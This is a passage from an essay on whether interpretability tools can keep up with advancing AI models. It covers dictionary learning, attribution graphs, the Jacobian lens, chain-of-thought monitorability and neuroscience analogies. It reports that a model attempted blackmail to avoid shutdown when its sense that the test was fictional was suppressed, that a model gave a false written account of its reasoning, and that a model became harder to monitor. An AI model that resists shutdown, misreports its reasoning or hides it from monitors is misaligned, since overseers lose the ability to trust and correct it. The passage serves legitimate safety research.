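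The two problems are easy to confuse because a poor dictionary can make ordinary concepts look strange. For example, absorption can produce a feature for "words that start with S, except *short*", which might look like a concept no person would have, even if the model doesn't think in such categories. Before treating an unlabelled feature as alien, researchers would need to check whether it appears in other dictionaries and whether it is a fragment or mixture of familiar features.

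### Training models with less to unpack

Another approach is to train networks that are easier to read. An early attempt changed the rule that computes a neuron's output so that strongly active neurons suppressed the others. More neurons then had a single recognisable meaning. But the weakly active neurons still carried many packed features in a less visible form, and a later step in the network amplified them again.

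In OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead restricted the network's connections by training transformers in which almost every weight is zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix, gradually lowering the number allowed. In the sparsest networks, fewer than 1 percent of the weights remained nonzero.

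Each neuron in such a network has few inputs, which makes its role easier to trace. For simple tasks, such as choosing the closing quotation mark in a line of Python, the researchers found circuits small enough to follow by hand. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary networks that predicted text equally well. The network could still do the task when the researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with its average values, but not when they did the same to the circuit itself.

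For a given size, networks with fewer non-zero weights are easier to interpret but perform worse. Making the network larger while keeping it sparse improves this trade-off, but the researchers estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. Barez and colleagues add that it is still difficult to keep the networks interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, whereas commercial models have billions. A developer that used this method for a leading model would lose most of its advantage over competitors.

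*Parameter decomposition* divides an existing network's weights, rather than its activations, into components. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues look for simple components that add up to the original weights, with most components unnecessary for any one input. A component is unnecessary for an input if removing it does not change the output. The method recovered the known mechanisms in several toy networks, including one with superposition.

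Parameter decomposition avoids a weakness of sparse autoencoders, which describe what a layer contains but not the computation that produced it. The original method required a lot of computation, though, because each component could be as large as the whole network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) uses much smaller components. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, each one needs about 8,000 numbers instead of 17 million. The paper tests the method on small networks with known mechanisms. Commercial language models are much larger, and nobody knows their mechanisms in advance.

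### How cost grows with model size

The compute needed to extract features depends on the method. Suppose researchers train a separate sparse autoencoder for each layer, with r features for each of the layer's d dimensions. Each autoencoder has about 2rd² weights, so a model with L layers needs about 2rLd². The model itself has roughly 12Ld² weights. With r = 32, the autoencoders are about five times as large as the model, whatever its size. The compute needed to train them grows faster than the model's only if larger models need more features per dimension, or more text to learn those features.

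Cross-layer transcoders grow faster because they connect each layer to all the later ones. Barez and colleagues give the number of weights as

(rd²/2)(L² + 3L).

For a model with 40 layers and 4,096 dimensions, a transcoder with r = 32 has about 460 billion weights, 57 times the model's 8 billion. Doubling both depth and width makes the model eight times as large but the transcoder about 15 times as large, at 7.1 trillion weights.

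According to the survey, training such a transcoder for Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with 9 billion weights, takes about 3,844 hours on one H100, a chip widely used for AI. At $3 an hour, that would cost less than $12,000. Barez and colleagues consider the method intractable for frontier models, but this figure alone does not show that. A model with three times the depth and four times the width of Gemma-2-9B would have roughly 430 billion weights. If r and the amount of training text stayed the same, its transcoder would need about 138 times the computation. At the same hourly price, that would cost about $1.6 million, which a large AI company could afford.

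The estimate is probably too low, because a larger model may need more features per dimension and more training text. Storing trillions of weights also creates engineering problems. The pattern that Templeton and colleagues found for rare concepts suggests that a dictionary of the size assumed in the estimate would not be good enough. When Anthropic published their results, it said that finding a full set of features with the same method would take far more computation than training the model had taken.

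People would also have to read the results. At one minute per feature, the 11.7 million live features in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary would take one person almost 100 years of full-time work, so researchers use AI systems to label them. Looking only at the most active features on each input would miss too many of the important ones. In one prompt that Templeton and colleagues examined, only three of the ten most active features were among the ten whose removal most affected the model's answer.

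## Following long or unspoken machine reasoning

Correctly labelling every feature in a model would still not explain how it reaches an answer, because the answer depends on how the features interact. Suppose 300 features are active in one layer, about the number researchers found active in Claude 3 Sonnet, and another 300 in the next. That makes 90,000 possible connections between them at a single token, before counting connections to earlier tokens.

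People who say that nobody could follow a superhuman system's reasoning may mean that the reasoning would be too long, happen without words, or contain steps no person could grasp. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others.

### Tracing a single answer

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed a method for tracing how features combine, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They replaced part of the model's computation with a cross-layer transcoder of 30 million features. The replacement is imperfect, so for each prompt they made up the difference with error terms, which nobody can interpret. They kept the model's original *attention patterns*, which set how much each token draws on each earlier one. They then calculated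 how strongly the active features raised or lowered one another's activity and the next token's score, and dropped the weak connections to produce an attribution graph.

The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers had to test it on the original. In the earlier example about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph's path to Austin runs through Texas. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. They also replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar question about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento", which it would not have done if it had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. The graph also contains a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

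To add 36 and 59, the model used two paths at once. One worked with rough sizes and led to a feature for "the sum is near 92". The other used a memorised table of last digits, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Schools teach addition this way, but the graph for this longer conversation contained the same two paths as before. According to Lindsey and colleagues, the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, which is a different process from learning to add.

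The last-digit feature was also active outside explicit addition problems. For example, it was active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year of publication. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, gives 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers that both end in 9, the predicted year became 1998. They could explain what the feature did, but not how the model had determined that a citation called for addition.

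Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, they say, they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Their most consistent finding was that the computation is very complicated, even for simple prompts.

### From one token to a long answer

An attribution graph explains why a model produced one token, given all the text before it. Explaining a 500-token answer would therefore take 500 graphs, and each token becomes part of the input for the ones after it. When the method works, a trained researcher usually understands a graph broadly within one or two hours. At that rate, a 500-token answer would take 500 to 1,000 hours, and 50,000 tokens of reasoning would take one person 25 to 50 working years.

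Most tokens are routine, so a researcher might graph only the important ones, but it is hard to know which those are. In one test, the model completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line, and the "rabbit" features also influenced words in the middle of that line. In a sample of 25 poems, when the researchers inserted a different planned word at the line break, the model ended the line with that word 70 percent of the time. Someone reading the poem would have had no reason to examine the line break. The researchers found such plans in only about half of the poems they studied, and they can't say whether the other half had no plan or their features missed it.

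A complete set of graphs would still leave out part of the reasoning. The method takes the attention patterns as given, so it can show what information came from an earlier token but not why the model attended to that token. In a long argument, choosing which earlier result to use may be a large part of the reasoning.

These gaps matter most when an auditor finds nothing wrong. Lindsey and colleagues say that a clean result from their current methods should only slightly reduce suspicion that a model is dangerous. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model's reasoning contains a dangerous step, and that the method would reveal such a step a quarter of the time. Finding nothing lowers that estimate only to 7.7 percent.

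### The steps a model could put into words

It would be much quicker to look only for the steps that a model is ready to put into words. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced a way to do this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The title refers to a neuroscience theory that the brain has many specialised processes and one small shared workspace. People can report what is in the workspace and reason with it deliberately, while everything else happens automatically.

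Their tool, the *Jacobian lens*, measures how a small change to the activations in one layer affects the final layer, both at the same token and at later ones. The researchers averaged this effect over a thousand prompts. If h is the activations in the earlier layer and h_final those in the last, the lens is the matrix

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h.

Researchers can multiply earlier activations by J, then score each token with the rule normally applied to the final activations. This gives a ranked list of the words that the earlier activations make the model more likely to produce, now or later. The averaging separates the words the model is generally disposed to produce from those it is about to produce in one particular context.

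Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave it the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and in the middle layers the list included "spider", which is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with one unspoken step, similar swaps produced the intended answer 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and in the larger Opus 4.5, and 54 percent of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. The lens can also show several steps in order. When Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing anything down, 21 reached the top of the list first, then 42, then 49.

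The researchers also checked whether other parts of the activations could have had the same effect. They built a separate representation of each unspoken step from the model's average activations on prompts that implied it, and split each one into a verbalizable part and a remainder. The verbalizable part held only about 10 to 15 percent of the variance, but swapping it alone gave the intended answer on 61 percent of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder gave the intended answer on 28 percent, and on only 6 percent when the researchers held the verbalizable part fixed.

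### What lies outside

The verbalizable part never accounted for more than 10 percent of the total variance in the model's activations. A small signal can have large effects, so that figure does not measure how much computation happens elsewhere. Experiments that removed the verbalizable part are more informative. Without it, Sonnet 4.5 could still classify text and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Anthropic concludes in its summary of the research that most of what the model does, including writing fluently and recalling simple facts, does not involve this part.

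The same information can be inside or outside the verbalizable part, depending on the task. To continue a passage with lines of even width, a model must track each line's length. Sonnet 4.5 did this well, but no numbers appeared in the lists, and swapping the directions that represent numbers did not change where it broke the line. When the researchers asked the model how long a line was, numbers appeared in the lists, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65.

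Flexible reasoning seems to depend on the part that is easiest to read, which is encouraging for an auditor because an unfamiliar plan would probably require such reasoning. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 played an assistant that could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an executive. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens's lists as the model read the prompt. The model normally never attempted blackmail in 180 trials, but it did so in 13 when the researchers removed the directions for such words. It had therefore behaved well partly because it recognised that the scenario was artificial, and the lens revealed that recognition before the model had written anything.

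Nearly all of this evidence comes from one company's study of its own models, although Hugging Face's *J-Space* includes a small reproduction on an open model.

### Would more capable models stay verbalizable?

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that language models might reason in something close to words because they can act only by producing tokens, so it is convenient to hold intermediate results in a format that already matches their vocabulary. This reason would also apply to a more capable language model, but less to a system that also acts in other ways. Gurnee and colleagues predict that a model able to generate images might develop a visual part of its workspace.

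They do not know how the workspace changes with model size. The swaps worked more often in Sonnet than in Haiku, but no more often in Opus, and three models from one family are too few to establish a trend.

Training could move reasoning out of the verbalizable part. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful behaviour might become automatic and bypass this part if training reinforced it enough. The same could happen to harmless skills, so a more capable model might do automatically what present models do in steps that the lens can detect.

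The lens also depends on the vocabulary that people have given the model. Each entry in its lists is a single token, so "prompt injection" (an attempt to control a model through text planted in its input) appears as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to notice that they belong together. The lists also do not show how the words are related. A reader can easily connect "spider", "legs" and "eight", but would find it harder to connect 25 words from an unfamiliar argument. A concept that no person has named might appear as loosely related words, or not at all. Some lists already make no sense to the researchers, who cannot tell whether these lists are noise, represent concepts without a one-token name, or have a meaning they have missed.

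### Reasoning that models write down

The easiest machine reasoning to read is the *chain of thought*, the text a language model writes before its answer. Anyone who knows the language can read it without special tools.

Models write their reasoning down partly because they have to. A standard transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out before producing the next token. For longer reasoning, it must write intermediate results into the text and read them back. The verbalizable workspace is also small. As Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, this workspace held only about six of them at once. Removing it harmed the model's results on school mathematics problems much less when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly, which suggests that the written steps served some of the same function. The other reason models write out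 their reasoning is that they learn to write from human text.

Even when a model needs to write its steps down, the text may not describe its computation. Lindsey and colleagues compared two problems in which a user suggested an answer. When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64, the graph contained a real calculation, and the model reached the right result whatever the user suggested. In the other problem, it had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, but it could not calculate the cosine. The user had suggested a final answer of 4, and the graph showed the model dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8, which it then presented as the cosine. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written reasoning changed to match. The reasoning was legible, but it would have misled a reader about where the number came from.

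A model's written reasoning could become harder for people to follow for several reasons. A model that can do more steps silently needs to write fewer of them down. Training that rewards only correct final answers does not encourage a model to keep its reasoning clear to people, so it may drift towards shorthand. If developers instead penalise reasoning that looks bad, they may teach the model to leave that reasoning out of the text.

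In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, shows "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" compared with earlier models. Monitorability is roughly how well someone can tell what a model is doing by reading its written reasoning. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that the measure was significantly lower than for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. The findings on evasion come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, and the company has seen no evidence of reasoning hidden in unrelated text. It thinks the problem may be mostly confined to tasks that need less reasoning, which a model can presumably do without writing much down. OpenAI also says that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety restrictions, and that preserving monitorability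 is a core goal of its research.

Whether a model needs to write out its reasoning depends partly on its design, which developers can change. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a *looped transformer*, which passes activations through the same layers more than once so that the model can take more steps before producing each token. The safety experts it quoted feared that other companies would take the technique further, until the reasoning was completely opaque, though they did not claim that it had necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. Gizmodo noted that Pachocki co-wrote a 2025 paper that called the chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way of overseeing AI systems.

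### Length, words or content

The worry about length has the strongest support. It applies even to reasoning in plain English. Reasoning that runs to 50,000 tokens is roughly 37,500 words and takes about two and a half hours to read, and a company may run a model millions of times a day. Tracing the computation beneath the text takes far more work, as the hours needed for attribution graphs show. Length doesn't make any single step hard to understand, but it means that people can check only a small sample of a model's reasoning or must rely on some other system to choose what they check.

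The evidence on reasoning that a model cannot put into words is more mixed, because people may still be able to describe it. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a false account of how it does addition, yet researchers explained its real method in a few simple sentences. Gurnee and colleagues also found that the features outside the verbalizable part mostly handled grammar and other routine processing. When a model cannot report its reasoning, researchers lose a quick way of reading it but still have slower ones. The problem would become more serious if a more capable system also did its important reasoning in a form it could not report.

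There is very little evidence either way on content beyond human understanding. The researchers could confirm the steps through Texas, "spider" and 21, and those in the other questions they used to test the lens, because they already knew the right steps. The unreadable lists and the three-quarters of prompts on which attribution graphs gave little insight might include reasoning that people could not understand, but the tools' known faults could also explain them. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to study tasks on which a model outperforms any person, where they would not know in advance which steps to look for.

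## Whether the tools will lag behind the models

The argument from pace is that even if researchers could read any particular model given enough time, a more capable one will be in use before they finish. A thorough reading of last year's model would then be informative about this year's only to the extent that the two work in the same way. This argument doesn't depend on models having alien concepts or reasoning that people can't follow.

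### MIRI's estimate

*Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, an online resource for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argues that interpretability seems unlikely ever to catch up with AI models at its current pace, because each generation of models is typically much more complex than the last. Its rough guess is that the field has made only between 1/50 and 1/5,000 of the progress needed to deal with AI's major problems. In early 2025, the field had an estimated 0.1 percent as many people and 0.01 percent as much funding as the work of making AI more capable, according to the same resource.

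The page compares current models with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue's engineers could have explained the whole meaning of every number in it. The page's example of a triumph in interpretability is far more modest. In late 2024, many language models wrongly answered that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, looked at which activations were strong when a small model, Llama 3.1-8B, gave this answer. Some had previously been strong on text about the attacks of 11 September, dates or Bible verses, and 9.11 does come after 9.9 when they are read as dates or verses. When the researchers suppressed the activations for dates and Bible verses, the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky writes that he applauded, but that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line program.

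The guess covers a hundredfold range, and no calculation supports it. But its exact value matters less than whether the distance the field has to cover is growing. Suppose the field's progress triples every year and the distance stays fixed. The field would arrive in about three and a half years if it is now 1/50 of the way, and in under eight if it is 1/5,000 of the way. If the distance also triples every year, the field never arrives from either starting point. The pessimism therefore depends mostly on the claim about complexity, for which the page gives no figures.

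### Amodei's race

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted most of this picture but thought interpretability could win its race with model intelligence. He wanted a kind of brain scan for AI, a check that is highly likely to reveal a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. He would "bet strongly" that interpretability would reach this point within five to ten years. But he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he considered it basically unacceptable to be totally ignorant of how such systems work.

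On these dates the scan would arrive between about 2030 and 2035, at least three years after the earliest systems that need it. To close the gap, Amodei wanted more researchers to join the field and other companies to invest in it. He also favoured controls on chip exports to China, which he thought could give democracies a lead of one or two years, part of which they could use for interpretability. He thought partial progress would help too, because each advance makes problems easier to find even if the scan is never complete.

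Amodei's view of the current state of interpretability is close to MIRI's. He writes that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. That would be 3 percent of the total at most. The share falls to about 1 percent, which is within MIRI's range, without the features that were never active in Templeton and colleagues' sample. Amodei and MIRI disagree about how fast the share will change. Amodei's main evidence is that a year earlier nobody could identify millions of concepts inside a model or trace its thoughts, and that by 2025 researchers could do both.

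### When coverage falls although reading improves

An invented example shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose the newest model has one million features and researchers can read half of them before the next model arrives. Each year, the number of features grows fivefold and the number researchers can read grows threefold. Nobody has measured either rate. The last column assumes that every old feature survives in the new model and that researchers can reuse all their earlier work.

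| Year | Features in newest model | Features read that year | Share read | Share with all earlier work reused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | 0.5 million | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 5 million | 1.5 million | 30% | 40% |
| 2 | 25 million | 4.5 million | 18% | 26% |
| 3 | 125 million | 13.5 million | 11% | 16% |

Without reuse, the share of features read is multiplied by 3/5 each year, so after three years it is 0.6³, or about 22 percent, of its starting value. Researchers have become 27 times as productive by then, and anyone who looked only at their output would think the field was thriving, but the number of unread features has grown from half a million to more than 111 million.

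Reusing earlier work helps, but the share still falls, because when output triples every year, all the earlier years together produce only about half as much as the latest year. A single breakthrough also helps only for a limited time. If a new tool made reading ten times as productive and the growth rates then stayed the same, the gain would be gone in four and a half years.

To stop the decline, reading has to grow at least as fast as the models do. It could if AI systems took over much of the labour, if the number of features grew more slowly than capability, or if developers slowed down. In this example, if no larger model appeared for two years after year 3 while reading kept tripling, researchers could read about 97 percent of the features in the existing model. This is the best case for Amodei's idea of using a lead to give interpretability more time, though it assumes that reading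 keeps improving at the same rate without new models to study.

The example also treats every feature as equally worth reading and equally hard to read. If an audit needed only a small, stable group of features, and auditors could find that group, falling coverage of the rest would matter much less. Real progress is also uneven, and the number of features that researchers have really read goes down when some turn out to be vaguer than their labels. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts that the breakthroughs of 2023 gave way to disappointment in 2024 and 2025, as researchers found that seemingly crisp features were much vaguer than they had thought. A feature labelled "God", for instance, might be active on any text that was vaguely religious or full of awe, or on text with no apparent connection to religion.

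Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that the tangled neurons in InceptionV1, an early vision model that shaped much of the field's thinking, resulted from flaws in the network's design and weak tools, not superposition. Later design changes made 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, with no change in the model's size or training data. Cammarata believes that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights without first training a second network to untangle them. If he is right, they could skip one of the most demanding steps in interpreting a model. But Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, presents this as a working hypothesis in an informal essay, and it conflicts with much of the evidence for superposition in language models. Even after understanding a neuron, researchers would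 still have to work out how the network uses it.

### Which benefit comes first

Soares argued in 2023 that good interpretability will speed up the models, so the growth of the tools and the growth of the models are linked. He expects that anyone who saw in detail how a language model works would find a mess of coincidences and hacks. Someone who understood the mess well enough to untangle it and aim the system at a chosen goal would also know how to make it faster and more accurate. He guesses that capabilities will benefit first, because researchers will probably learn what is wrong with an architecture before they learn how an AI is misdirected. Safety research would then always be catching up, since anyone nearby could use the new insights to build a stronger model.

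If Soares is right, more money for interpretability might not improve coverage at all. Goodfire's *intentional design* describes AI as an anomaly in the history of technology, because the technology is advancing much faster than people's understanding of it. The company wants interpretability to guide the design of better models.

But there are reasons to expect the opposite order. Developers already improve models very effectively through large-scale trial and error, and design based on understanding would have to become very good to compete with that. Auditing has no equally strong alternative, and even partial understanding can improve it. Showing that a model is deceiving its users may also take less understanding than rebuilding the model without its inefficiencies. Cammarata's account of InceptionV1 even suggests that improving a model can make it easier to interpret, since engineers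 made the changes to help deep layers learn better and accidentally made the model more readable. None of this settles the order, and Soares offered his claim as a guess. But it does mean that a forecast shouldn't assume every advance in interpretability narrows the gap with the models.

### How late the studies came

The history of the field gives a rough test of the claim that the tools will lag behind the models. The table starts with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. In 2022, *Interpretability in the Wild*, by Wang, Variengien and colleagues, explained how the smallest version of GPT-2 completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". It traced this behavior to a circuit of 26 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Barez and colleagues count the paper among the studies that extended circuit research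 from vision models to language models.

| Model | Released | Main study | Delay | Stronger model from the same developer by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | February 2019 | Wang and colleagues, November 2022 | 45 months | GPT-3 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, June 2024 | 15 months | GPT-4o |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | March 2024 | Templeton and colleagues, May 2024 | under 3 months | Claude 3 Opus |
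| Claude 3.5 Haiku | October 2024 | Lindsey and colleagues, March 2025 | 5 months | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Gurnee and colleagues, 2026 | 3 to 13 months | Claude Opus 4.5 |

The delays have become much shorter since GPT-2, although a simple version of the argument implies that they should have grown. Better tools don't explain all of that change. Hardly anyone worked on the internals of language models in 2019, and the later studies come from developers who could examine their own models before anyone else. GPT-2's delay also depends on which study is counted, since a blogger had already applied a simpler technique to it in 2020. The table includes only models that somebody studied closely, which makes the field look faster than it is.

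In every row, though, the developer had a stronger model by the time the study appeared. The studies also covered only part of each model. Gao and colleagues extracted features from GPT-4 without explaining how it reasons, and Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The delay before a complete reading is longer, and for these models it is still growing. In November 2026, more than seven years after GPT-2's release, nuppal was still working out how to replace the model's parts with readable features to find the circuits behind a single behaviour (*Tracing Feature Circuits*, 2026).

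Attempts to read a network's weights directly, as a programmer reads code, are at an even earlier stage. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked in a one-layer transformer for connections that seem meaningful but are useless or harmful by-products of superposition. Until then, they had lacked a trained transformer in which they could point to specific examples. Researchers can now say something about a new commercial model within months, but they are still learning to read very small models fully.

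### Analysis before release

The delay can fall to zero when the developer looks inside a model before releasing it. Developers report such tests in a *system card*, a document that accompanies a new model. An early example appears in Anthropic's September 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. As in the blackmail test with the Jacobian lens, the model misbehaved more often when researchers suppressed its internal representations of fake or suspicious situations. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, says in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that this work influenced his view of how to do interpretability.

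The practice continued in April 2026, when Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview had a separate section on "white-box" analysis, meaning analysis of the model's internals. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), all the company's recent system cards include evidence from interpretability. So tools for reading models no longer always arrive after the models do. However, these examples all come from one company, and they show only that researchers answered particular questions in time, which is much less than a general check.

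In February 2026, Anthropic set itself the goal of using interpretability in its alignment assessments in a way that gave meaningful evidence beyond behavioural tests. *Previous goals* (2026) records that the company had only moderate confidence in achieving this, partly because applying the techniques to new frontier models might take longer than the time available before release. For models that Anthropic uses internally, the official responsible can allow temporary use before the audit is complete, and the document says that he or she usually will. Anthropic could therefore be using a highly capable model before auditors have finished examining it.

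### The 2027 target

Amodei's essay also stated Anthropic's goal that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". That is a strong claim, because it requires some estimate of the problems the tools miss. Anthropic's publications since then have been more modest. In October 2026 it reported that interpretability had become an important part of its alignment assessments, and that it had tested its safety arguments on models it had deliberately made misaligned, but less extensively than it had intended. It then retired the February goal while it considered which goals would help alignment most, and none of the dated goals left on its public roadmap is for interpretability.

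Anthropic's interpretability team has also changed its priorities, as Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team used to focus mainly on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. It now gives more weight to work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misalignment that a model does not put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

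Lindsey presents this shift as a response to demand, because models have behaved badly in real incidents and investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. It could also be taken as a concession to the argument from pace, since the long programme has given way to whatever can help soon. Lindsey's other reason, which gives the objection more support, is that Claude Mythos 5.2, a recent model, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. As models do more of their work this way, auditors have to recover from the activations more of what they could once read as plain text, so their task can grow even if the number of features does not.

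### How fast the models are moving

Current measures of pace favour the pessimists. *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (ABC News, November 2026) reported an outside group's finding that Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as quickly as the year before. At that pace, a study that still takes six months would leave twice as much progress unexamined. The finding can't be used in the invented example, because it concerns the speed of development at one company and not the number of features in its models.

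New versions are also arriving about as fast as the fastest study in the table. Templeton and colleagues published their work on Claude 3 Sonnet 11 weeks after its release. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra at the start of September 2026, and by 19 November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* listed alongside new models from Anthropic and Google. A successor released that soon may differ little from the model before it, so much of what researchers learned about the earlier model should still apply. Established tools can also be quick to apply to a new model. The Jacobian lens needs only an average over a set of prompts, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that reveals a model's intermediate steps more reliably and can simply replace the original. New methods take longer because researchers have to invent and test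 them.

Anthropic's own forecast leaves interpretability little time. In its roadmap, the company considers it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams, including teams that develop AI. That is three years before the earliest date Amodei's bet implied for a reliable scan. The same systems might speed up interpretability, but coverage will keep falling unless they help it more than they help the development of new models. Anthropic has promised to publish, by 15 January 2027, either policy proposals for addressing the pace of AI development or its reasons for deciding against them.

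## What slow progress in neuroscience shows

Interpretability is a young field, so its own record is weak evidence of how far it can get. Critics often argue from neuroscience, where researchers have worked on a similar problem for over a century. They say that a brain is a trained network, because evolution and learning adjusted its connections much as training adjusts a model's weights, and that a century of study has not decoded it. Artificial networks are already very large and still growing, so the critics conclude that researchers will probably fail to decode them too.

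The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott make a version of this argument in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They point out that few psychologists try to explain a person's behavior by adding up every neuron's contribution, and that people often can't explain even their own choices, such as why they took one parking space rather than the next. They think the most advanced AI models are now about as complex as human minds, so a clear step-by-step account of a model's reasoning is a lot to expect.

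The online resource for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which also contains MIRI's low estimate of progress in interpretability, uses the comparison differently. According to *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, neuroscientists know more about the brains of AI researchers than those researchers know about their AIs, even though neuroscientists cannot read out every neuron. It attributes this partly to neuroscience's age and funding, but also takes it as a sign that interpretability is hard. If neuroscientists do know more, their field has done fairly well with poor tools and is a less obvious example of failure. Three well-studied cases give a better idea of what has held it back.

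### A worm with 302 neurons

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons. In 1986, biologists published a map of the connections between them, traced with an electron microscope. According to *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (2024), this was the first such map, or *connectome*, for any organism. The map shows which neurons touch and how many contacts they share, but often not how strong a connection is or whether a signal along it makes the next neuron more or less active.

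In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) measured how well the map predicts the worm's neural activity. They genetically altered worms so that a pulse of light could activate a chosen neuron and active neurons would glow. In 113 worms, they activated one neuron every 30 seconds and recorded the others in the head. This covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs there. In 1,310 of the pairs, or 6 percent, the second neuron responded reliably enough to count as connected to the first.

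They then simulated the same experiment using the connectome. They estimated the strength of each connection from the number of contacts, and inferred from gene activity whether it was excitatory or inhibitory. Pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger real ones, but the predicted sizes were less accurate than assuming the average response for every pair. Many neurons directly connected to the activated one reliably failed to respond.

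When Randi and colleagues kept the map and chose the strengths and signs that best fitted their measurements, the match improved but was still poor, so the map had to be missing something. Part of what it misses is that neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells they do not touch. In mutant worms that lack a protein needed for much of this release, the map predicted responses somewhat better. The researchers also found 53 pairs of neurons that seemed to communicate only through these chemicals. Their worms were not entirely normal, since they moved at about a seventh of the usual speed, and some of the mismatch may come from the simulation's assumptions.

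Researchers can predict more when they combine the map with recordings. *A data-driven biophysical network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) describes a model of about 15 neurons that control crawling. Recorded activity from more than 100 other neurons drives the model, which reproduces the worm's seemingly random switches between crawling forwards and reversing. But even a good account of a neuron may hold only some of the time. In *Brain-wide representations of behavior spanning multiple timescales and states in C. elegans* (2023), Atanas, Kim and colleagues worked out how neurons across the worm's brain represent its behaviour. They found that some neurons change what they represent when the worm's state changes.

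The worm, a popular example because it has only 302 neurons, is weaker evidence about AI than it seems. Biologists struggled mainly because they lacked data. In an artificial network, the weights give the sign and exact strength of every connection, and no signals travel outside those connections.

### Predicting when a fly will feed

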